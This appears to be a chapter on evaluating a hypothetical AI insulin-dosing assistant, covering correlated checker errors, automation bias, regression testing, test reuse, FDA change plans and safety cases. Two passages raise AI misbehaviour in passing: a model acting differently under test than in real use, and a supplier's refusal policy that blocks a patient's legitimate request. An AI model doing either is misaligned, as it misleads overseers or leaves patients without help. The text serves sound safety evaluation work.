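*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) reports a less severe result. On shifted data, a common conformal rule that offers no guarantee for this kind of risk exceeded a 10% target in 9 of 27 tests. The paper's own method exceeded it in 3, but answered only 56% of cases, compared with 74% for the common rule.

These guarantees also cover only the population as a whole, so the company would have to calibrate a separate threshold for users with kidney disease.

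### Two checkers that make the same mistakes

The company can have a second model check each dose. If the assistant and the checker each accept 5% of dangerous doses as safe, and their errors are independent, both will accept a given one 5% × 5% = 0.25% of the time. In general, for error rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation ρ between the errors:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

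With a correlation of 0.3, the result is 0.25% + 0.3 × 4.75% = 1.7%, almost seven times as high.

Engineers met this problem long before language models. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately and the system takes a majority vote of their outputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version ran on a million random test cases, and even the worst succeeded on more than 99% of them.

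Given the versions' failure rates, two or more would have failed on the same case about 126 times if they had failed independently. This happened 1,255 times, and in two cases eight versions failed together. Several of the shared mistakes were conceptual. For instance, more than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson concluded that voting may still help, but less than it would if failures were independent. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people are trying the idea again because language models have made it much cheaper to write many versions of a program.

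Language models also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on questions with four possible answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas choosing randomly among the wrong answers would give 33%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

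Adding more models to a majority vote helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models judge whether one sentence follows from another. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.391, so the formula for effective sample size gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent votes. The majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such item. People often disagreed about the items, so these figures may not apply to questions with clear answers.

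*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found the same pattern in mathematics, where answers are easy to check. All 67 models tested got the same 17 of 330 problems (5.2%) wrong, while the correlations between pairs of models predicted that all of them would fail on only 2.3%. Because no model answered those 17 problems correctly, a vote among these models could be right on at most 94.8% of the problems.

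Choosing a checker from another developer, a common precaution, may not help much. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested 15 open models on true and false statements. Both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of the false statements when the researchers used the models' written answers, and 9.1% when they used *probes*, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The probes did better because they were more accurate, though their errors were just as correlated. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, shared errors rose slightly. A more accurate checker may therefore help the insulin company more than one that differs more from the model it checks.

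Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without specialists. The company could ask both models whether 14 units is safe for a user and, separately, whether it is dangerous. If a model answers yes to both questions, one of its answers must be wrong. But if a model consistently classifies a dangerous dose as safe, its answers don't conflict, so this check misses the most convincing errors.

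A checker can also miss the same errors that abstention misses. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that when models from OpenAI and Anthropic gave the same wrong answers to science questions, both tended to be confident. The sample was only 46 questions, but the result suggests that a dangerous dose that passes the confidence threshold may also get past a second model. The company should therefore test the whole chain together. It should also measure the checker on dangerous doses that the assistant actually produced, because planted ones may be easier to catch. If the checker caught only half of the real ones, the rate would fall from 3 in 10,000 to 1.5 in 10,000, which is still above the limit.

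### Narrower use and fixed rules

The company can also exclude the users for whom the assistant works worst. In the earlier example, excluding patients with kidney disease would lower the overall rate from 0.975 to 0.5 in 10,000. Some of these patients would still get through because they don't know they have the disease or skip the screening question. If a fifth of them did, the rate would be about 0.6 in 10,000. Excluding these patients also means that 5% of potential users lose the service, and they may then ask a general chatbot instead. To measure how much the exclusion lowers the error rate, the company can test with simulated users who answer the screening question wrongly about as often as real patients do.

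A fixed rule can handle the dangerous step instead of the language model. The model would still conduct the conversation and pick out the blood sugar reading, the planned meal and recent injections. An ordinary program would then calculate the dose with a formula and limits that the user's doctor has set. Engineers can verify and debug this program in the usual way.

The remaining errors would come mostly from wrong inputs. If the model records 80 grams of carbohydrate instead of 18, the program will apply the formula correctly but still produce the wrong dose. The assistant could show the user these numbers and ask for confirmation. This would catch the model's mistakes in reading the message, but not an injection the user has forgotten. Fixed rules also make the product less flexible, because any situation the formula doesn't cover has to go to a nurse. The company can measure the gain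 by comparing the numbers the model extracts with the true ones and counting how often the difference would make the dose dangerous.

### How much human review catches

Suppose a nurse approves every dose before the user sees it. To lower the rate from 3 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000, nurses would have to stop at least two thirds of the dangerous doses. They might not, because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it.

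*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. They saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The radiologists' accuracy depended heavily on the suggestion:

| Experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
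|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group misrated more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong, and that accuracy would not be enough for the insulin company. The suggestions were staged, though, and an overdose may be easier to notice than a misrated mammogram.

Other studies also found that people defer to wrong AI advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation in which 223 health professionals were less accurate with wrong AI advice than without AI. It adds that showing the reasons for a recommendation doesn't reliably help, and sometimes makes people trust wrong recommendations more. Training may help more. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation of breast imaging, residents with more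 radiology training were much less prone to automation bias, but only 20 took part.

A trial with real patients was more reassuring. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers looked for signs that doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments. They could not distinguish the clinical notes of doctors who had its help from those of doctors who did not. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but an average over all notes could hide deference in the few cases where the chatbot was wrong. People may also ignore good advice. In an earlier trial, summarised in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well by itself.

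A nurse at the insulin company who reviews 200 doses a day would see a dangerous one only about every 17 working days, and it is hard to stay alert for something so rare. As with the specialists who score its tests, the company could have nurses write down their own dose first, and it could plant dangerous doses to count how many they stop. Reviewing all 100,000 daily conversations at five minutes each would take about 8,300 hours a day, so after a pilot the company could probably afford to review only the doses that a confidence score or checker had flagged.

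### When errors accumulate over many steps

So far, each conversation has counted as one case. An AI agent may take a hundred steps to finish a task, and an error in any of them can spoil the result. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all n succeed is pⁿ:

| Success per step | Chance of 100 steps without an error | Steps before the chance of success falls to half |
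|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 |

Cutting the error rate per step by a factor of ten allows tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) argues from this that small gains in accuracy, which look unimportant on short benchmarks, can greatly lengthen the tasks an agent can finish. The same relationship makes strict limits on failure harder to meet for long tasks. For a 100-step task to fail at most once in 10,000 attempts, each step may fail only about once in a million.

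Real agents don't follow the formula exactly. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* finds that a model's accuracy changes during a task, and that models sometimes correct their own mistakes. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls the assumption that errors are independent a useful baseline but not an established law. Failures cluster at certain stages, and tasks tend to either go well or go badly wrong, for reasons researchers can't yet reliably predict.

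One reason for the clustering is that later steps build on earlier ones. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how a small early mistake can stay in an agent's notes or files and distort everything that follows, while the results still look consistent. Suppose the insulin company extends its assistant to manage doses for a week, and on Monday the assistant records a user's weight as 95 kg instead of 59. Every dose it calculates from that weight will be too high, and a check that compares Friday's dose with Thursday's will find nothing unusual.

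*LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) proposes auditing each step independently before the agent continues. If an audit caught and corrected 90% of errors, a success rate of 99% per step would become 99.9%, and the chance of finishing 100 steps without an error would rise from 37% to 90%. This again assumes that the auditor doesn't share the agent's mistakes, and the audits add work to every step.

Some steps also matter more than others. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run in which an agent took 98 actions in 22 minutes. Only two of them, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person, changed anything outside the agent's own work. The insulin company could therefore reserve its most expensive checks for the few steps that can hurt someone, such as recording the user's weight or recommending a dose.

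## Retesting after the system changes

Every repair to the insulin assistant produces a new version, and earlier test results describe the old one. Suppose version 1 completed 29,956 test conversations without a dangerous dose, and the company then adds one sentence to the model's instructions, telling it to ask about kidney disease. The model receives that sentence in every conversation, so any answer could change, and those results are now evidence only about version 1. The tests of the unit converter still apply because its code hasn't changed.

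*Regression testing* means rerunning earlier tests after a change to see whether anything that used to work has broken. The company's regression tests should include every failure it has confirmed and a large sample of conversations that the assistant handled well. The company should rerun all of these tests, because nobody can tell in advance which of a language model's answers a change will affect. Programmers of ordinary software can often rerun only the tests that involve the changed code.

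### Comparing two versions on the same cases

Suppose the company gives the same 2,000 conversations to the old and new versions and counts any dose outside the range that specialists accept as an error:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 1,838 | 22 |
| Old version wrong | 40 | 100 |

The new version fixes errors in 40 conversations and introduces errors in 22 others. The number of conversations with errors falls from 140 to 122, and the error rate falls from 7.0% to 6.1%.

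*McNemar's test* shows how easily chance could produce such a gain. It ignores the 1,938 conversations in which both versions were right or both were wrong. If the versions were equally good, each of the other 62 would be as likely to be a fix as a new error, like the toss of a coin. With b fixes and c new errors:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (40 − 22)² / (40 + 22) = 5.2

Two equally good versions would produce a value this high about 2% of the time (3% by an exact calculation). If the company had tested each version on a separate set of 2,000 conversations, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 25% of the time, partly because one set might contain harder conversations than the other.

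Specialists should still read each of the 22 new errors, because the net gain doesn't show how serious the errors are or whom they affect. Most of the 40 fixes might have corrected doses that were slightly too low, while 3 of the new errors might be overdoses. Or 15 of the 22 users might take steroids, which would mean the update has harmed one group. Some of the 22 errors may be unrelated to the update, since a model's answers vary from run to run. The company can check by repeating each of these conversations several times with both versions.

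A comparison of this size gives little evidence of whether the new version meets the company's limit of 1 dangerous dose in 10,000 conversations. Even a version with three times that rate would average fewer than one dangerous dose in 2,000 conversations, so the new version still needs its own test of 29,956 conversations.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of Fibresolve, software that looks for a scarring lung disease in chest scans, on the same 300 patients. The old version made 78 errors and the new one 72. They disagreed on 10 patients, so the update fixed 8 errors and introduced 2 new ones. The published McNemar result is p = 1.00, but that figure fits a comparison of how often each version diagnosed the disease, which was 63 times for both. The exact McNemar test on the errors gives p = 0.11,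 so the improvement could easily be due to chance.

### How a test set wears out

A test set becomes less trustworthy each time developers use its results to decide what to try next, even if they never train on it. Suppose they try a series of changes that have no real effect. Each version still gets 62 of the 2,000 conversations differently from the original, half of them better and half worse on average, and the developers keep whichever version scores best:

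| Useless versions tried | Average net gain of the best one | Its apparent error rate | Its true error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| 5 | 9 | 6.5% | 7.0% |
| 20 | 15 | 6.3% | 7.0% |
| 50 | 18 | 6.1% | 7.0% |
| 100 | 20 | 6.0% | 7.0% |

If a company tests 50 new versions that are no better than the old one, the best of them will typically show a gain of 18, the same gain that looked convincing in the paired comparison. McNemar's test is valid only if the company chose the new version before seeing its results on these conversations.

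Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, studied this problem for medical software. Four of the six researchers work at the FDA. The team simulated a developer who starts with the best possible model, so no change can improve it, and tries 50 changes on the same 100 test cases, looking for any that score well by luck. When each change had to pass only an ordinary significance test, the procedure approved at least one inferior model 75% of the time. By the end, the model's AUC (the chance that it ranks a random true case above a random non-case) had risen by at least 0.02 according to the tests, but had actually fallen by 0.025 on average.

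That example involved a small test set and a developer who was trying to exploit it. Results from large public benchmarks are more reassuring. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) describes new test sets that researchers built for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of pictures that developers had reused for years. Models generally scored lower on the new pictures, but those that had done better on the old test also did better on the new one, so reuse had done little or no damage to comparisons between models. This is less reassuring for the insulin company, which needs to know the error rate itself and not just which version is better.

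### Keeping a test trustworthy

The simplest remedy is a sealed final test. The developers test on one set of conversations as often as they like. A separate team keeps a second set hidden from them and runs it once, on the version the company intends to release. If that version fails and the developers study its errors, the sealed set becomes a development set and the company needs a new sealed set.

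If a company can't afford a new test set each time, it can limit what developers learn from the old one. In *The Generic Holdout* (2018), developers learn only whether a version passed. Even this gives them some information, so the threshold has to become stricter. Over 15 tests, there are 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 different modifications a developer could try, depending on which versions pass. Dividing a permitted 10% chance of error equally among them would leave about 3 in a million for each, so few real improvements would pass.

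Feng and colleagues' methods are less strict. When a change passes, its share of the permitted error goes to later changes, and the threshold depends on how similar successive versions are. In a simulation with 800 test cases and a developer who simply retrained the model on new data, the equal division approved 2 changes on average and the best of the new methods approved 5.5. The new methods still kept the chance of approving any unacceptable change to 10%.

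Another approach is to give developers a slightly wrong score. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) introduced the reusable holdout, an algorithm that adds random noise to the results. If a version's real score is 93.9%, the developers might see 93.6% or 94.3%, which makes it harder to tune the model to individual test cases. The method has a mathematical guarantee, but Feng and colleagues point out that such methods need very large test sets or a lot of noise, which makes them impractical for much of medicine.

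Fresh data for every version avoids the problem but costs the most. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives a formula for the total number of cases needed to test T versions:

n = T × ln(2T / δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the permitted error in each measured rate, and δ is the chance that any of the measurements is off by more than ε. For ten versions, with ε at 2 percentage points and δ at 5%, the total is about 75,000 cases.

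Even with fresh data for each test, the insulin company is more likely to release a version that passed by luck if it tests many candidates and releases the first that passes. If ten versions all have a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance that at least one gets through its own 29,956 test conversations without a failure is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 53,000 conversations without a failure per version. The company should use its development set to choose one candidate, and run the final test only on that one.

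### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

In the United States, a change that could significantly affect the safety of an authorised medical device usually requires a new submission to the FDA. A law passed in December 2022 gave manufacturers an alternative, the *predetermined change control plan*. When a manufacturer first submits the device, it lists the changes it plans to make and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan.

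The contents of a plan are the subject of FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), final guidance that the agency issued on December 4, 2024. It issued the guidance again on August 18, 2025, according to National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025). A plan has three parts, which for the insulin assistant could look like this:

| Part | Example |
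|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Retrain the model up to twice a year on new conversations, to reduce dangerous doses for users with kidney disease |
| Modification protocol | Collect and label data from new clinics. Release the new version only if it gives no dangerous dose in 29,956 fresh conversations and loses no more than 1 percentage point of accuracy in any listed subgroup. Tell users what has changed |
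| Impact assessment | Retraining may make doses less accurate for other users. The subgroup tests should detect this. Several rounds of retraining may have a larger combined effect |

The protocol must state its acceptance criteria in advance. If a new version misses them, the maker records the failure and doesn't release that version. The maker may test again only if an investigation shows that the cause was unrelated to the plan, such as a fault in the test equipment.

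The FDA also expects makers to compare each new version with both the original device and the version it replaces. The comparison with the original matters when the criteria allow a small loss in performance. Fibresolve's plan required evidence that the update had not lowered sensitivity or specificity by more than 10 percentage points. If a maker compared each version only with the one before, three updates could each lose almost 10 points and pass, leaving the device nearly 30 points worse than the original.

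The guidance includes a question about what will prevent developers from learning too much about test data that a maker plans to reuse, but it doesn't prescribe a method. Fibresolve's maker tested the update on the same 300 patients that had supported the original authorisation. None of these patients were in the training data, but version 1's results on them already existed when the company developed version 2. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues list the reuse as a limitation.

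Changes to a device's intended use fall outside these plans. The insulin company could not use one to offer the assistant to children, for example. The FDA gives the less obvious example of software that sounds an alarm when a hospital patient becomes unstable. Its plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms. After retraining, the maker notices that the software can now also predict instability before it begins. The maker needs a new submission to advertise this, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* adds that a plan doesn't let the maker replace the model without restriction. The European Union's AI Act has a similar exemption for changes that the maker defined at the first assessment, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act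 doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be.

Few device makers use predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) so far. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%, had one. The researchers found a list of modifications for 90% of the plans, a protocol for 83% and an impact assessment for 72%. They worked from FDA databases, so some of the missing parts may exist in documents that aren't public. They call the low number a missed opportunity and could not identify why more makers don't use the plans. Numbers seem to be growing, since *Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Carvalho, 2025) counted only 15 AI-enabled devices with a plan by the end of 2024.

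### When the supplier changes the model

If the insulin company rents its language model, the supplier may change the model without the company's involvement. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists several things a supplier's model can influence, including refusals, content policies and output format. A stricter refusal policy could stop the model from answering a user with very high blood sugar. If the model began to write "12.0 units" instead of "12 units", a badly written dose checker might read 120. Such changes can be abrupt, as when the grader at MagicSchool began failing most answers after a vendor's upgrade.

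*Version pinning*, in which the product always requests one fixed version of the model instead of the newest, reduces this risk. But suppliers eventually retire old versions, and a pinned model can still give different answers when the supplier changes its chips or the software that runs them, so the company also needs a contract that guarantees notice of these changes. Thirty days' notice would be too short to score 29,956 conversations at five minutes each, which would take ten full-time specialists more than six weeks.

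Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) advises device makers to negotiate both version pinning and notice of changes now. Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions, had asked the agency in 2024 whether rerunning a test every night would be enough to detect an unannounced change. It would not be enough for rare failures. Suppose a device maker reruns 500 conversations a night and the rate of dangerous doses rises from 1 to 10 in 10,000. The chance of seeing at least one dangerous dose the next night is only 39%.

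The nightly run is more useful for detecting that something has changed. If about 10 of the 500 recommended doses normally differ from the night before, and one night 60 do, the company can ask the supplier what happened and start a full retest. The conversations used in the nightly run should be separate from those in the sealed test, because the supplier receives them every night and could later train on them.

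In *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, an August 2026 discussion paper that sets no policy, the FDA asked the public how device makers should detect and evaluate changes to other companies' models that could affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Comments closed on October 19. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the options for controlling changes range from a note in the maker's own quality records to FDA authorisation before the change takes effect.

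A predetermined change control plan is one option, but it fits this case badly. The FDA wants such plans to describe specific changes, and the insulin company can't describe a model that its supplier hasn't built yet. The company could specify in advance the tests that any replacement must pass, but the FDA would have to accept those tests in place of a description of the change.

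## Arguing from test results to a claim of safety

If the latest version of the insulin assistant gives no dangerous doses in its final test, the company still has to explain why this means that it will give one in at most 1 in 10,000 conversations with real users. The test used simulated users, and the specialists who scored the answers may have missed something. A *safety case* is a written explanation of this kind that other people can check step by step.

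A safety case starts with a *top claim*, which is what the company wants to show, and the *context* in which the claim holds, such as the system's version and the kind of user. An *argument* splits the top claim into smaller claims and explains why together they support it. *Evidence*, such as test results, supports the smallest claims. A good safety case also records doubts about each step.

### A small case for the insulin assistant

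The top claim is that the assistant recommends a dangerous dose in at most 1 of 10,000 conversations. The context is version 4 of the assistant, used at home by adults with type 2 diabetes, with a majority of three specialists deciding which doses are dangerous. The company argues that the top claim follows from five smaller ones:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The test covers the situations that real users are in | A supervised pilot of 3,000 conversations | The pilot may have missed rare situations, and volunteers may differ from customers |
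| 2. The assistant behaves the same in tests as in real use | A separate model could not tell test transcripts from pilot transcripts | The assistant may notice differences that the other model missed |
| 3. Specialists notice 90% of dangerous doses | They caught 90 of 100 planted ones | Real ones may be harder to notice |
| 4. The assistant meets the limit in the test | Specialists found no dangerous dose in 33,300 conversations | An assistant that just misses the limit has a 5% chance of passing |
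| 5. The company sells the version it tested | Version records and a contract with the model's supplier | The supplier may change its chips or software |

The third and fourth claims leave no margin for error. The specialists caught 90 of 100 planted doses, but they could still miss as many as 16% in the long run. If they miss that many, 33,300 clean conversations show only that the rate is below about 1.08 in 10,000, which is slightly above the limit. The company could fix this by testing about 36,000 conversations.

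The first claim is the weakest, and adding test conversations based on the same pilot would not strengthen it, because the pilot may have missed some situations entirely. A pilot of 3,000 conversations has a 5% chance of missing a situation that comes up in 1 of 1,000 real conversations, so if there are 20 such situations, it will miss one on average. If the assistant gave a dangerous dose in more than a tenth of the conversations where that situation came up, those errors alone would exceed the limit. A pilot of 10,000 conversations would almost certainly include all 20 situations, but nurses would need more than 800 hours to approve the doses, and the participants would still be volunteers.

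### Origin and notation

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Other British industries, including offshore oil and gas, adopted them later. Under this approach, the regulator sets a goal and the operator argues that its design meets it. British operators generally have to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which means they may stop when the cost of reducing a risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

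Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), rectangles hold the claims, called goals, parallelograms hold the strategies that split a goal into smaller ones, and circles hold references to the evidence. Feakins and colleagues cite a 2014 figure that three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this notation.

Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) is another notation. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) used it in a set of templates for autonomous systems with machine-learning components, which they wrote for a British defence laboratory. They build arguments from five kinds of step, and the insulin case uses all of them:

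- **Concretion** makes a vague claim precise. "The assistant is safe" becomes "a dangerous dose in at most 1 of 10,000 conversations".
- **Decomposition** splits a claim into parts, as in the table.
- **Substitution** replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about an equivalent thing. The company replaces real conversations with simulated ones.
- **Calculation or proof** derives a value, such as the highest error rate compatible with 33,300 clean conversations.
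- **Evidence incorporation** attaches a record, such as the specialists' scores, to the claim it supports.

Each step needs a *side claim* that explains why the step is legitimate. The side claim for the substitution is that simulated conversations resemble real ones, and this is the weakest part of the insulin case. Bloomfield and colleagues often omit side claims to keep their diagrams short, but say that a real case would need to state and justify them. A reviewer who sees only a diagram without side claims could miss the most doubtful part of the argument.

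### How reviewers attack a case

Reviewers look for *defeaters*, reasons a claim might not hold. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a pilot in which 5 of 3,000 conversations contained a dangerous dose. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. For example, if the specialists saw the assistant's dose before they wrote their own, their scores are weaker evidence, although the assistant may still be safe.

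One common defeater of a safety argument is a hazard missing from the company's list. Suppose a couple both have diabetes and share a phone. The assistant could use the husband's injections to calculate the wife's dose, but the company assumed one user per phone and left this hazard off its list. A reviewer is more likely to find this gap by making a separate list than by checking whether the company's list looks complete.

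Reviewers also check whether the evidence comes from a different version of the system. The company might have tested version 3 with users who have kidney disease, then reused the results for version 4, reasoning that the new version only shortened the model's instructions. The company would still have to repeat the test or show that the change made no difference, as it would after any change to the instructions.

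Confirmation bias is harder to detect, because the people who write the case usually want it to succeed. Suppose the test produced two dangerous doses, and the company removed both conversations on the grounds that the simulated users had behaved unrealistically. That may be true, but nobody checked whether the users in the 33,300 conversations without a dangerous dose were more realistic. If the company counted the two failures, it would need a test about twice as long. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest writing a *counter-case*, an argument that the claim is false. The company could give a second team the same evidence and ask it to argue that the assistant exceeds its limit. Bloomfield and colleagues also held two workshops at which outside experts looked for defeaters in their templates.

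Without such attacks, a safety case can become what critics call "paper safety", a document that approves a decision somebody has already made.

### Putting a number on confidence

Some engineers want to calculate how confident a reader should be in the top claim. Suppose experts judge each of the five smaller claims to be 95% likely to be true. If the claims are independent, the chance that all five are true is:

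0.95⁵ = 77%

If at most one of the five claims can be false, the chance that all of them are true is 1 − 5 × 5% = 75%. If the claims can only be false together, the chance is 95%. To be sure of 95% in the worst case, the experts would need to be 99% confident in each claim. Even then, 95% is only a minimum for the top claim, since the assistant could meet its limit even if one of the supporting claims were false.

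This calculation shows that several steps that are each fairly certain can lead to a doubtful conclusion, and it helps the company see which doubt to reduce first. But the probabilities are hard to defend. No test shows that the pilot is "95% likely" to have covered every important situation, and the people who choose that figure may have an interest in the result. Small differences in the figures can greatly change the result, as they do in the Bayesian method for reducing the number of tests. The calculation also omits any necessary claim that everyone overlooked.

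Bloomfield and colleagues treat statistical confidence separately from the additional doubt that defeaters create. A side claim must then justify the method for combining the two. They call this "calculus of confidence" a research topic, and expect that reviewers will often reduce each doubt until they consider it insignificant, then call their confidence "adequate". This avoids false precision, but two reviewers may both write "adequate" when one means 70% and the other 99%. The insulin company could reasonably give numbers for what it has measured, such as the specialists' detection rate, and describe the remaining doubts in words.

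### Standards for driverless vehicles

Safety cases are more developed for driverless vehicles than for other AI products, partly because test driving alone can hardly prove that deaths are rare. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) suggests a limit of one death in 10 million hours of operation. To confirm that they meet this limit, a hundred cars would have to drive day and night for about 34 years without a death. A car maker therefore has to combine test drives with simulations, hazard analyses and evidence about the car's design.

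UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, calls for developers to do this in a safety case. Bloomfield and colleagues count it among the standards that set high-level objectives but don't prescribe how to meet them. Two narrower standards can supply parts of the argument. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a broken sensor, while ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when low sun keeps a working camera from detecting a pedestrian. The double dose of insulin is a hazard of this second kind, since every part of the assistant worked correctly. ISO 21448 classifies scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers can test the known hazardous scenarios directly but must search for the unknown ones.

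An operator can use evidence such as Waymo's published crash figures, mentioned earlier. They include 5 injury crashes with pedestrians, against a human benchmark of 66. The exact 95% upper limit for that count is 10.5, so the figures support a rate of at most 16% of the benchmark. They also include 6 head-on collisions, against a benchmark of 7. The upper limit for that count is 11.8, so the true rate could be up to 1.7 times the benchmark.

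Both calculations treat the benchmark as exact. Anyone basing a safety case on these figures would also have to argue that the benchmark describes human drivers on comparable roads, and that the current software is at least as safe as the versions that drove most of the miles. Because Waymo updates its software, the second claim is open to the same objection as the insulin company's old kidney test.

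### The United Nations regulation

In June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards approved two regulations that UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. They have similar technical content but different legal effects. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, which typically include the EU's members, Japan and South Korea, and these countries recognise each other's approvals. A Global Technical Regulation is a template for a wider group that includes the United States and China, and each country decides whether to put it into its own law.

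The binding version, Regulation No. 185, was not yet in force in early December 2026. It counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object by late January 2027, six months after the United Nations (2026) issued its notice on July 30. Officials are still working out how to apply the rules. A guidance document that covers the structure of safety cases, among other things, went to the forum's November session, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules.

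The regulations cover vehicles that do all the driving under defined conditions, including those that can ask a person to take over. A manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. For this it needs:

- a *safety management system*, meaning the people and procedures that control risk from design until the vehicles leave service
- a safety case with claims, arguments and evidence
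- test results from simulation, tracks and real roads, with reasons to trust each method
- a way to monitor vehicles after release and report serious events

A UN session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) notes that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass/fail criteria. This approach suits software that keeps changing. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026) argues that one-time approval does not suit vehicles whose makers update them over the air.

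A flexible standard is harder to enforce. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposal under which manufacturers explain how they apply the comparison with a careful human driver, and no approach is presumed better than another. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, told the US road safety regulator NHTSA that the comparison is insufficient without objective criteria. It also warned that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and called for independent assessment. It wanted companies to report miles driven as well as crashes, because crash counts alone do not give a crash rate.

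NHTSA has not committed to the UN template. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) reports that in October 2026 the agency gave the UN working group an outline that listed a safety case as a potential chapter.

### What an auditor checks

The European Commission's own rule for fully automated vehicles predates the UN regulation and describes an audit in detail. Under the original 2022 text, which the Commission has since amended, the approval authority or a technical service acting for it does the following:

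1. It inspects the hazard analysis, which must work both from hazards to the design and from the design to hazards. The rule names FMEA, fault trees and STPA as suitable methods.
2. It checks that the test plans cover a reasonable range of scenarios and that the manufacturer has completed them.
3. It makes spot checks to see whether the safety argument is understandable and logical, and whether the manufacturer has built what the documents describe.
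4. It has the vehicle tested on a track and in real traffic, and simulates faults in individual components by feeding them false signals.
5. It audits the safety management system. The resulting certificate is valid for at most three years.

The rule also sets fixed requirements. At speeds up to 60 km/h, for example, the vehicle must avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at no more than 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the vehicle must slow by at least 20 km/h before any impact. The manufacturer has to show that the vehicle is no riskier than a manually driven one, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario, so good results on motorways cannot make up for bad ones at crossings. An identification number for the approved software helps auditors notice when evidence comes from the wrong version.

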